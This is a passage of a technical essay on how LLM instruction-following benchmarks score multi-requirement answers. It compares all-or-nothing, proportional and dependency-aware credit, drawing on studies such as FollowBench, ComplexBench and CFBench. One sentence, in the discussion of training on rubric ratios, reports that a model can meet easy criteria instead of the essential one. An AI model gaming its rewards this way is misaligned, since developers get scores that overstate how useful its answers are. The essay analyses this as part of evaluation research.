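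Three annotators agreed closely on these labels, with a kappa of 0.88 on the tenth of the material they all labelled, but it isn't obvious where "partial" begins. In one example, a model had to write two sentences without the letter "e". The first sentence had none and the second had four, and the annotators labelled the response "no" rather than "partial".

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI research agents on 101 tasks with 2,593 criteria. Each criterion is scored 1, 0.5 for partial success, or 0, and then weighted. Counting partial success as failure lowered the score of Google's agent from 67.7 to 61.5 percent, OpenAI's from 66.4 to 59.7 and Perplexity's from 56.6 to 48.7, but did not change their order.

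The half points also made the judging less reliable. Judging models matched human experts with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 when there were two grades, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when there were three. Some of that drop comes from the extra option, since a judge that guesses will be right less often with three grades than with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit made grading more ambiguous without distinguishing the systems any better.

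*SBAR-LA*, which describes a scoring sheet for health-care students, reports that raters had similar difficulty choosing between partial and full completion. Reliability improved once the researchers reduced each item to two grades, which recorded only whether a student had attempted the task. Partial completion therefore counted as success, whereas Sharma and colleagues, who also gave yes/no verdicts, counted it as failure.

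A finer scale can also separate kinds of failure. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for partial success where the criterion permits it, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. DRFR scores a missing drug warning and a false one the same, although the false one may do more harm. In the 2026 paper, one answer met one of its seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, scoring 35.7 out of 100. Counting only the fully met criterion would have given 14.3.

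### The case for counting parts

Proportional credit discards less information than all-or-nothing credit. The eight verdicts on the hotel prompt can form $2^8 = 256$ patterns. All-or-nothing credit reduces these to two possible scores, while proportional credit reduces them to nine. If two models never produce a perfect answer, but one usually meets seven requirements and the other usually meets two, only proportional credit shows the difference.

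That matters most on tests so hard that every model's joint satisfaction rate is close to zero. However, *RubricCraft* (2026), a paper on grading spreadsheet work, warns that graded credit and binary success measure different things, and that spreading scores further apart doesn't in itself improve the grading.

The best argument for counting parts is that it shows where a model fails. Qin and colleagues labelled each question by the kind of requirement it tests. All six models did best on content and style and worst on numbers and linguistic rules, such as the chain of letters in the Star Wars task, and a developer can act on that result. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, likewise records which criteria passed, which failed, how much each counted and where the judges disagreed.

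Strictly, this is an argument for keeping the verdicts, which a benchmark with an all-or-nothing headline score can also publish. You can't tell from a single DRFR of 86 percent what went wrong either. But if every requirement belongs to exactly one type, the overall DRFR is a weighted average of the scores for each type, so a developer can work out how many points the model lost on each type. The joint satisfaction rate can't be divided this way, because an answer that breaks both a word limit and a format rule fails only once. InFoBench doesn't fully meet the one-type condition, since a question can have up to three labels.

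Partial credit can also help in training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) rewards a model for the share of criteria it meets. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) accepts that all-or-nothing rewards are often too sparse, but finds proportional rewards ambiguous because an answer that misses the word limit can earn the same reward as one that misses the format.

Partial credit has had mixed results as a training reward. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model trained with an all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 overall, compared with 53.6 for a proportional reward and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two. The paper suggests that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the model to meet every criterion, and that errors in judging individual criteria may add noise to the proportional reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained models on pairs of requirements from IFBench. When a model started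 much better at one requirement than the other, rewarding only complete success sometimes taught both faster, though in other such cases only partial rewards worked. When the model started about equally good at both, either reward tended to work.

### What the ratio assumes

Reading proportional credit as the degree to which an answer succeeds involves four assumptions:

1. **Equal worth.** Each of the $n$ requirements contributes $1/n$, whether it concerns the JSON format or the word limit.
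2. **No interaction.** Meeting a requirement adds the same amount whatever else the answer gets right or wrong.
3. **A privileged list of parts.** There is a correct way to divide the request, or at least every reasonable way gives the same score.
4. **Compensation.** Success on one requirement can make up for failure on another.

When requirements have equal worth and don't interact, each adds $1/n$ to the score, so meeting one compensates for failing another and the total stays the same. Compensation is usually still possible when the requirements have different weights, but it then takes several minor successes to offset a failure on an important requirement.

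InFoBench relies heavily on its list of questions. To judge an answer, GPT-4 is given the answer, any text that came with the instruction, and the questions, but not the instruction itself. Qin and colleagues assumed that the questions cover everything the instruction requires. If the experts left out a requirement, GPT-4 cannot detect the omission. The experts also had to agree that each question was atomic, but one of the hotel questions covers both the number of reviews and the number of customers. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats bundled criteria as a defect because they prevent consistent partial credit.

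### Testing compensation on the shop's order

The shop's request from the first section asked for valid JSON with the order number, at most 50 words and no phone number. Suppose answer D meets every requirement except that it has 60 words. Answer E has 40 words, but its final bracket is missing, so it isn't valid JSON. Both get 0.75. The shop's software can't read E at all, but it can process D unless the word limit is a hard one. In that case the shop has a reason to prefer D, so one success doesn't always make up for one failure.

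The problem gets worse as requirements are added, because a single fatal mistake lowers the score by only $1/n$ when there are $n$ requirements. Suppose the request had also set 16 easy conditions, such as writing in English and using no emoji, and E met them all. E would rise to a score of 19/20, or 0.95, but the software still couldn't read it.

Now suppose an employee copies the order into a form by hand. The missing bracket doesn't matter to them, and they may even prefer E's brevity. For this reader, proportional credit is a reasonable approximation. Whether meeting some requirements makes up for missing others depends on how someone will use the answer, which the verdicts don't record.

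A defender of DRFR could reply that it was meant to compare models over hundreds of prompts, not to score a single answer. If fatal mistakes make up about the same share of every model's failures, the ratio may still rank the models correctly. That is less likely once developers train on the ratio. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that when every criterion has a fixed value, a model can meet the easy criteria instead of the one that matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection to weighted sums, because strong performance on additional criteria can offset failures on essential ones.

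Each requirement can be graded by degrees without letting a high score on one make up for a low score on another. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each requirement a score between 0 and 1 and take the lowest as the score for the whole answer. They argue that completely violating one requirement is a failure even if the answer satisfies most of the others. With yes/no verdicts, the minimum is the same as all-or-nothing credit, but with graded verdicts the two can differ. If D's 60 words earn 0.8 on the word limit and E's broken JSON earns 0, the average is 0.95 for D and 0.75 for E, while the minimum is 0.8 for D and 0 for E. The minimum fits the shop's software better, but it ignores everything except the worst requirement, so an answer that earned only 0.8 on all four would score the same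 as D.

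## Why the two scores separate as requirements are added

On prompts with two or more requirements, the joint satisfaction rate is usually lower than the average satisfaction rate, and the gap can be very large when there are many requirements. Part of the gap is arithmetic, and the rest depends on whether a model's misses are concentrated in a few answers or spread over many.

### What arithmetic allows

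Take a test in which every prompt has $n$ requirements. Let $p$ be the average satisfaction rate and $J$ the joint satisfaction rate. $J$ can't be higher than $p$, because an answer that meets every requirement counts fully towards both rates, while a partly successful answer raises only $p$. There is also a lower limit. The average answer misses $n(1-p)$ requirements, and every failed answer has at least one miss, so the share of failed answers is at most $n(1-p)$. Together,

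$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1-n(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; J \;\le\; p$$

Between these limits, $J$ depends on how the misses are distributed across responses. The usual simplifying assumption is that a model meets each requirement independently with the same probability $p$, which gives $J = p^n$.

Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $n = 5$. A hundred prompts then have 500 requirements, of which the model misses 50.

| How the 50 misses fall | Answers with at least one miss | Joint satisfaction rate |
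|---|---|---|
| One per failed answer | 50 | 50% |
| Independently | about 41 | 59% |
| Two per failed answer | 25 | 75% |
| Five per failed answer | 10 | 90% |

Bunching misses on fewer answers raises the joint rate, because only the first miss on each answer lowers that rate. Independence gives a joint rate close to the minimum here, since two misses seldom fall on the same answer by chance when misses are rare. The range of possible joint rates widens with longer lists. With ten requirements and the same $p$, the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 90 percent, and independence gives 35 percent.

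Real requirements vary in difficulty, and so do real prompts, but these two kinds of variation move the joint rate in opposite directions. If a model always meets one requirement and meets another 80 percent of the time, the average is 0.9 but the product is 0.80, slightly less than $0.9^2 = 0.81$. For a given average, unequal requirements within a prompt always lower the product. Now suppose the model meets every requirement on half of the prompts, and meets each of five requirements 80 percent of the time on the other half. The average is again 0.9, but the joint rate is $(1 + 0.8^5)/2$, or 66 percent, compared with 59 percent if all the prompts were equally hard. The verdicts within each prompt are still independent, so a joint rate above $p^n$ doesn't prove that one failure causes another.

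The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same as the list grows. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added up to five coding rules, such as a maximum line length, to 1,140 programming tasks and used a program to check whether the code followed them. Claude 4 Opus met a single rule on 88.8 percent of tasks, so the formula predicts 55 percent for five rules, but the model met all five on 46.8 percent. GPT-5 did better than the formula predicts when it received the rules one at a time and revised its code after each. It met a single rule on 84.9 percent of tasks, which predicts 44 percent for five, and it met all five on 48.5 percent. Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to multiplication, which does account for its approximate size.

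### FollowBench

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from simple instructions such as "Recommend 5 films to me" and adds one requirement at a time, up to level 5. At level 1 the films must be Chinese, and at level 2 they must also date from before 1990. Each level is a separate prompt with its own answer. The 820 prompts cover requirements on content, situation, style, format and following a pattern from examples, plus a mixed category.

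Programs check the tasks with definite answers, and GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones. GPT-4 is given every version of the instruction from the first to the current level, so it can identify what each step added. On 100 sampled answers, its decision on whether an answer met every requirement matched the majority of three experts 88 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent without the earlier versions. The same version of GPT-4 was also one of the 13 models tested, so it judged some of its own answers.

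FollowBench reports three figures, including the hard satisfaction rate (HSR), which is the joint satisfaction rate at a given level, and the soft satisfaction rate (SSR), which is the average satisfaction rate. Every prompt at a level has the same number of requirements, so the pooled average and the per-prompt average are equal.

The third figure, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from level 1. Let $S_{i,k}$ be 1 if the answer to instruction $i$ at level $k$ meets all $k$ requirements, and let $g$ be the number of starting instructions. Then

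$$\text{CSL} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\max_{l}\Bigl(l \times \prod_{k=1}^{l} S_{i,k}\Bigr)$$

A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 gets 2 for that instruction.

GPT-4 had the best results in 2023. The last row of the table raises its average rate to the power of the level.

| GPT-4, in percent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (SSR) | 84.7 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
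| Joint (HSR) | 84.7 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 61.9 |
| Joint rate if independent | 84.7 | 59 | 43 | 35 | 20 |

At level 5, the actual joint rate is three times what independence would give and not far below its upper limit of 72.3, so GPT-4's misses appear to cluster heavily in the same responses. The results for each category show that much of this clustering comes from the way FollowBench scores its tasks.

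| GPT-4 at level 5 | Average | Joint | Joint if independent | Misses per failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 98.0 | 90.0 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Format | 93.3 | 80.0 | 71 | 1.7 |
| Content | 80.8 | 72.0 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Situation | 69.0 | 50.0 | 16 | 3.1 |
| Mixed | 56.0 | 40.0 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Example | 42.5 | 42.5 | 1 | 5.0 |

In the example category, each of the 13 models has an average rate equal to its joint rate at every level. The prompt shows five worked examples, and a higher level mixes in more question and answer templates. The model has to reply in the template that fits its own question. There is only one thing to check, so a wrong reply at level 5 counts as five misses. Some content and situation tasks work similarly. A mathematics problem gets longer with each level, but the check is still whether the final answer is right.

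Part of the gap also comes from averaging over unlike categories. Applying the formula to each category separately and averaging the six results gives about 36 percent instead of 20, which leaves about 26 points between the formula and the real joint rate. Style and format account for fewer than two of those points. The rest come from the other four categories, which all include tasks that programs mark by accuracy or exact match.

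Style is the clearest case because the judge marks each requirement separately. At level 5, GPT-4 missed three of 150 style requirements, each in a different answer. With so few misses, the share of answers that met every requirement is almost the same as it would be if misses were independent. Weaker models give a better test, and their misses did cluster somewhat. Qwen-Chat-72B met 86.0 percent of the style requirements at level 5. If its misses were independent, 47 percent of its answers would have met all five requirements, but 56.7 percent did. With only 30 prompts, that is a difference of about three answers.

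GPT-4's CSL of 3.3 is the average length of an unbroken run of successful levels. Jiang and colleagues read it as a limit of about three requirements, but GPT-4 still met all five requirements on 62 percent of level-5 prompts. If success at one level had no bearing on success at the next, GPT-4's joint rates would produce a CSL of about 2.5. The higher actual figure suggests that some starting instructions suited GPT-4 at every level and others didn't.

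Jiang and colleagues also measured failure consistency, which is how often a model that fails at one level also fails at later ones. It was 42.2 percent for GPT-4, which writes a new answer at each level and often recovers, so its joint rate could rise from level 3 to level 4. It was 64.0 percent for ChatGLM3-6B, the weakest model by joint rate. They suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to the number of requirements. A simpler explanation is that ChatGLM3-6B failed more often overall, so one failure was more likely to precede another. Across levels 2 to 5, it failed 67 percent of prompts on average, compared with 29 percent for GPT-4.

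### Lists of up to twelve requirements

Vasileva extended the range to twelve requirements in August 2026 and checked them only with programs. Her 36 types of requirement include avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of sentences and solving a logic puzzle in JSON. A generator draws a set at random, shuffles it and rejects it if two requirements clearly conflict, such as sentences that get steadily longer and sentences that alternate between short and long. It rejected about 32 percent of sets of four and 98 percent of sets of twelve. She gave 4,527 prompts to 15 models from eight families. She made 444 of the prompts impossible on purpose and analysed those separately.

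With one requirement, the models succeeded 70.7 percent of the time. With eight, they met 40.7 percent of individual requirements but all eight on only 5.7 percent of prompts. With twelve, the figures were 29.2 and 1.4 percent. The average rate fell smoothly, roughly as

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,n-1}$$

Vasileva fitted this curve to lists of one to eight requirements, and it predicted the averages for lists of nine to twelve to within 0.2 points. The joint rate dropped below half at seven requirements for the best model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

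Her explanation is that failures are nearly independent, so the joint rate is roughly the product of the separate rates. The pooled figures don't show this. If every model met each requirement independently 40.7 percent of the time, the joint rate for eight requirements would be $0.407^8$, or about 0.08 percent, but the actual rate is more than 70 times that.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very different models, because a single strong model can keep the joint rate up while barely changing the average. On lists of eight, GPT-5.5 met 80.2 percent of requirements and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1 percent. Raising each model's own average to the eighth power and taking the mean of the 15 results gives about 1.5 percent, and three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5.

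Some types of requirement are also harder than others. On lists of eight or more, models avoided a forbidden word 87 percent of the time but hit an exact number of characters only 4.5 percent of the time. A prompt's chances therefore depend on which requirements it contains, and prompts with easier ones raise the joint rate. A formatting mistake could also make an answer fail every requirement at once. Models had to put their final answer between two tags, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left the tags out of about 27 percent of its responses. The programs then checked its written-out reasoning as if it were part of the answer.

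An experiment with retries suggests that some prompts are consistently hard for a given model. Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt met every requirement. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, at least one of five succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^5$. The gain was about two fifths of what this formula predicts, because the models kept failing in the same way. Retries and self-correction each let a model handle one or two more requirements. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference.

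Better evidence for near-independence comes from comparing verdicts within one model and one list length. For 601 pairs of requirement types, Vasileva calculated the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The mean was +0.067, and 54 percent of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Pairs that depend on the same feature of the text had the highest values. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between a required number of sentences and an acrostic formed by the first letters of the sentences, since one sentence too many breaks both.

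Even a correlation of 0.067 between verdicts can have a large effect over a long list of requirements. Suppose the chance of meeting a requirement varies from answer to answer just enough to give every pair of verdicts that correlation (the beta-binomial model). With five requirements and an average rate of 90 percent, the chance of meeting all of them rises only from 59 percent under independence to 63 percent. With eight requirements and an average of 40.7 percent, it rises from 0.08 to about 0.5 percent, a factor of six. The product formula can therefore be far off for the whole list even when each pair of verdicts is nearly independent. GPT-5.5 met every requirement on at least half of the prompts with six requirements, although its average rate of 85.8 percent on those prompts would give only 40 percent under independence.

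Multiplication explains only part of the decline. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met a lone requirement 98.4 percent of the time. If it had kept that rate on lists of eight, and the requirements were independent, it would have met all eight 88 percent of the time. But its average rate on those lists was 80.2 percent, which under the same assumption predicts a joint rate of 17 percent. Most of the predicted drop for this model therefore comes from $p$ falling as the list grows. Vasileva found that the difficulty of a requirement on its own didn't vary significantly with list length, so harder requirements on the longer lists probably don't explain the fall in $p$. Having to meet other requirements at the same time makes each one harder to meet.

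### Interference between requirements

One possibility is that some requirements interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for this by randomly combining instructions from a set of 22 program-checked ones, in stacks of up to 20. As the stack grew from one instruction to 20, the average satisfaction rate fell from about 96 percent to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 percent for GPT-5-mini. In one case, GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions. It followed the one to output valid JSON, which made it fail four others, including those requiring a markdown heading and a line of plain text beginning "Summary:".

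They then tested all 231 pairs. For instructions A and B, they calculated

$$\text{interaction} = P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the success rates when the model gets each instruction alone. A negative value means that the pair did worse than the separate rates predict. Fifteen pairs are logically impossible, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. Among the other 216, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse than predicted on 26, or 12 percent. (The published 95 percent interval runs from 4.6 to 11.6 percent and so leaves out the estimate itself.) Sonnet always managed exactly five bullet points on their own, and always managed a section listing its assumptions, but never both together. Presumably it wrote the assumptions as extra bullet points.

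Anand and Chattaraj's own counts cast doubt on their conclusion that conflicts between pairs of requirements drive the collapse, at least as a general explanation. Sonnet did significantly better than predicted on 42 pairs, about as many as it had conflicts, even counting impossible pairs. GPT-5-mini's average fell the most, yet it had the fewest conflicts of the three models, and they attribute its collapse to accumulation instead in a note to the counts.

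They also left impossible combinations of instructions in the stacks, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts for them. The JSON instruction alone conflicts with nine of the others. Given all 22, even a perfect model would have to break at least four, so it could follow at most 82 percent. Some of the fall to 60 percent was therefore unavoidable.

These results do not necessarily contradict Vasileva's, because her generator had already removed the clearest conflicts and the two studies use different baselines. Anand and Chattaraj start from each instruction on its own, so anything that makes two instructions harder than one can be counted as interference. Vasileva compares verdicts only among prompts of the same length that contain both requirements, so her average rate already includes any general loss of performance.

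Her method can also miss real interference. Suppose a model always meets requirements A and B when it gets them separately. When it gets both, it meets A 90 percent of the time and B 50 percent, and its failures on the two are independent. It then meets both 45 percent of the time, while the expected rate based on the separate results was 100 percent. Anand and Chattaraj would record a severe conflict, but the phi coefficient would be zero because, among prompts that contain both requirements, the failures coincide no more often than chance.

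So it can be true both that some requirements make others harder and that failures on them are mostly unrelated once they are on the list together. But Vasileva also concludes that no choice of requirements could reduce the collapse, and weak correlations don't establish that. To test it, she would have to compare how often a model meets requirement A when B is on the list with how often it meets A when another requirement replaces B.

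A low success rate on combined requirements is weak evidence that they interfere with each other unless it is compared with a baseline. In *BENCHAGENTS*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on scheduling meetings and writing long texts. For most models, the share of answers that met every requirement was little more than half the share of requirements met. They note that every model struggled when a text had to put some content in a particular place and other content in a particular order. The best model did both less than 60 percent of the time, although models did better on each separately. A model that met each of two independent requirements 75 percent of the time would meet both 56 percent of the time, so this result could occur without interference.

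### Sudden jumps

The product formula can also make steady progress look abrupt. Keep the number of requirements at ten and let the average rate rise:

| Average satisfaction rate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rate for ten independent requirements | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The joint rate barely changes as the average rises from 50 to 70 percent, but it climbs steeply over the last few points before 100. The slope of $p^n$ is $np^{n-1}$, so when the average $p$ is close to 1, raising it by one point adds almost $n$ points to the joint rate.

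Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in smaller models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. In arithmetic, for example, the usual score gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, its chance of getting an $n$-digit answer right is roughly $p^n$. When the three researchers instead measured how far GPT-3 models' answers were from the correct ones, the improvement was gradual. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

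Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the idea of emergent abilities, replied that exact match is often what people care about, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. That is a fair point about usefulness, and it applies to the shop's JSON as well, but a jump in the score still needn't reflect a jump in the underlying skill. Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a stronger objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance level until the models' prediction error fell below a certain threshold. On the knowledge test MMLU, the threshold remained even with continuous scores, which suggests that all-or-nothing scoring can create some jumps but doesn't explain them all.

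The stacking study has a similar complication, in that the average rate for two of its three models stayed fairly level at first and then fell more steeply. Multiplying verdicts can't have caused that bend, because an average doesn't multiply them. The impossible pairs may have contributed, since their number grows roughly with the square of the stack size, from an average of 0.6 in a random stack of five to 12 in a stack of twenty.

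In Vasileva's data, the joint rate falls gradually as requirements are added, although she compares her results to emergent abilities and calls the fall a "phase transition", the physicist's term for an abrupt change such as freezing. The curve she fitted is close to a plain exponential, in which each added requirement reduces the rate to about 69 percent of its previous value, whether it is the second requirement or the eighth. The point at which a model "breaks down" therefore depends on the success rate chosen as the standard. Vasileva chose 50 percent, and GPT-5.5 met that standard with up to six requirements. At 90 percent, she estimates that most models can handle one or two at most.

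## Requirements that depend on each other or matter unequally

Even when a model's failures on different requirements are statistically unrelated, the harm from one may depend on another. For example, broken JSON makes the shop's order number useless, whether or not the number is correct. Proportional credit doesn't account for this because it treats the worth of an answer as a sum. The conditions under which worth can be represented as a sum are a topic in measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent things such as preferences.

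### When worth is a sum

An additive score gives each requirement a weight $w_i$ and adds up the weights of the requirements that an answer meets:

$$V = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \cdots + w_nv_n$$

Proportional credit is a weighted sum in which every weight is $1/n$. If two answers both meet the word limit, or both break it, that requirement adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which one ranks higher. A weighted sum can therefore represent the shop's preferences only if the way the shop ranks outcomes on some requirements doesn't depend on whether the others are met. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call this preferential independence in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

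The shop's preferences fail this test. The shop prefers an answer with the order number to one without it if the JSON is valid, but has no preference if the JSON is broken, because its software can't read either answer. An additive score can't match both preferences, because it gives the order number the same weight in every answer, and that weight would have to be above zero for valid JSON and exactly zero for broken JSON.

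Some preferences reverse depending on what else is present. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) describes a shopper who wants buns with her burgers but would rather buy nothing than buns alone. Similarly, in a written answer, the line "The table below lists our prices" is useful if there is a table and misleading if there isn't.

Checking requirements one at a time can miss a dependence between them. Suppose someone asks for a report with a contents list, page numbers and a cover picture, and always prefers having each of these to not having it. They would choose the picture over the page numbers if the report had no contents list, but the page numbers over the picture if it had one. No additive score can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the page numbers both less and more weight than the picture. The economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 theorem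 on additive value therefore requires independence for groups of attributes as well as for single ones, as *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) points out.

For attributes that vary continuously, such as price or weight, independence of every group guarantees an additive score if there are at least three attributes and some technical conditions hold. David Krantz and colleagues set out the general theory in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Yes/no requirements are harder to handle because a verdict can't be adjusted in small steps until two outcomes are equal in value. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found in 1959 that with five or more yes/no items, a ranking can satisfy independence throughout and still fit no set of weights. They were studying judgements of probability, but the mathematics is the same, and *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*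 (2011) states their result in terms of sets of items.

Such a ranking lacks a property called finite cancellation. Suppose two piles contain the same number of answers, each requirement is met equally often in both piles, and each answer in the left pile is paired with one in the right. The two piles have the same total score under any weights, so the left pile's answer can't be at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. A ranking of finitely many outcomes fits some set of weights exactly when it passes this test for piles of every size. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) credits the theorem to Kraft and colleagues and to Dana Scott, who published on it in 1964.

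The shop's ranking fails with only two answers in each pile. The left pile has one answer with both valid JSON and the order number, and one with neither. The right pile has one answer with only valid JSON and one with only the order number. Each requirement is met once in each pile. But the answer with both is better than the one with only valid JSON, and the answer with neither is as good as the one with only the order number.

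With five requirements, the conflict can be much harder to see. Suppose someone has these four preferences among answers to a request with requirements a to e:

| Preferred answer meets only | Other answer meets only |
|---|---|
| a | b, d |
| c, d | a, b |
| b, e | a, d |
| a, b, d | c, e |

Each column contains a, b and d twice and c and e once, so the columns have equal totals whatever the weights. No weights can therefore fit all four preferences, but a ranking that contains all four can still satisfy independence.

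### Withdrawing credit when a prerequisite fails

Some benchmarks account for dependence between requirements in their scores. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions about the answers. Some instructions only list requirements. Others are chains of tasks to do in order, or selections, where a condition determines which requirements apply. One selection asks for an introduction to a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

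In a selection, every question about the chosen branch depends on whether the answer followed the right branch. In a chain, every question about a task depends on the questions about the task before it. If $r_q$ is the verdict on question $q$ and $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions it depends on, the adjusted verdict is

$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p \in \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

The final score is InFoBench's pooled average, calculated from the adjusted verdicts.

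Proportional credit gives answers D and E the same score, 0.75, because each meets three of the four requirements. D has 60 words instead of 50, and E lacks its final bracket. If the order number depends on valid JSON, E loses credit for both and scores 2/4, or 0.50. If the word limit and the absence of a phone number depend on it too, E scores 0. D keeps its 0.75 in both cases. The choice of dependencies has a large effect in the longer version of the request, which adds 16 easy conditions. There, E's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90 if only the order number depends on the JSON, and to 0 if everything does.

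ComplexBench handles such cases by type of instruction, which can be too strict. One of its chains requires the year the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then the background to the work, then its impact. An answer with the wrong year also loses all credit for the background, although a reader could still use that part. Wen and colleagues say only that a later task may depend on an earlier one, but their scoring treats it as dependent in every chain.

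The rule also makes chains look harder than they are. GPT-4 scored 88.1 percent on plain lists, which have no dependencies, and 78.7 percent on the simplest chains. Suppose a model met each requirement 88.1 percent of the time, independently, in chains as well as lists. On a chain of two tasks with two questions each, it would score 88.1 percent on the first task and $0.881^3$, or 68.4 percent, on the second, for an average of 78.2. Real chains vary in length, so the comparison is rough, but the rule could account for most of the gap.

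Wen and colleagues tested the rule against human preferences. They took 500 pairs of answers from five models, covering 200 instructions, and asked annotators to pick the better answer in each pair or call a tie. They then checked how often the automatic scores matched the annotators' judgments.

| Scoring method | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, with the dependency rule | 0.614 |
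| Yes/no questions, without it | 0.574 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 0.512 |

With the dependency rule, the scores agreed with the annotators on 20 more of the 500 pairs. That is strong evidence for the rule if it corrected 20 pairs and introduced errors in none, but the gain could be chance if it corrected 80 and introduced errors in 60. Even with the rule, the scores disagreed with the annotators on nearly four pairs in ten. None of the three methods used all-or-nothing credit, so the experiment doesn't show whether all-or-nothing scores would have agreed with the annotators more or less often.

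Similar rules have since appeared for other kinds of work. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, gives credit for a conclusion only if the response also states every conclusion it rests on. *WEAVE* (2026), which tests agents on linked coding tasks, uses the term "phantom credit" for points earned on a task with an unfinished prerequisite. It caps each task's score at that of its least complete prerequisite. If an agent completes half of a prerequisite and all of the task that builds on it, both get 0.5.

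Withdrawing all credit makes the score more sensitive to judging errors, because a judge that wrongly rejects valid JSON also wipes out everything that depends on it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit instead. A judge gives each criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and they adjust it to

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

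where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if prerequisite $j$ fails. They set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. If valid JSON is a strong prerequisite for the order number, E gets 0.2 for the number and 2.2/4, or 0.55, overall.

They also set $\lambda$ to 0 for criteria that apply only under some condition. A penalty for failing to mention medical uncertainty, for example, should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A plain sum would deduct the points even if the answer gave none, so recognising dependencies can raise a score as well as lower it.

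Lv and colleagues trained two small models with three versions of the reward and compared their average scores on three benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, no dependencies | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| All dependent credit withdrawn | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Dependent credit reduced | 72.6 | 73.9 |

In training, withdrawing all credit for requirements whose prerequisites failed worked worse than ignoring dependencies. This seems at odds with the ComplexBench result, but a training reward serves a different purpose from a score that compares finished answers. The model also learns from the judge's errors, and when credit is withdrawn, it gets no signal for improving a part whose prerequisite still fails.

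Criteria can also depend on each other without one being a prerequisite for another. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) argue in *ExecRubrics* that weighted sums can't express alternatives, penalties or overrides either. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a scoring rule might reward other antibiotics and penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, without a warning. The researchers had language models write scoring rules as short programs, which can include such conditions. In their experiments, though, each program scored one criterion, and the researchers added up the results with equal weights. The programs often picked the better answer more reliably than a judging model did, but this result can't show that handling dependencies between criteria was the reason.

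### Putting essential requirements first

CFBench, a Chinese benchmark of 1,000 instructions, divides requirements into primary and secondary ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, report three scores for it. The constraint satisfaction rate is a per-prompt average of the share of requirements met, and the instruction satisfaction rate is the joint satisfaction rate. They calculate the third, the priority satisfaction rate, in two steps. If an answer misses any primary requirement, it gets 0. Otherwise, let $A$ be the share of secondary requirements it meets:

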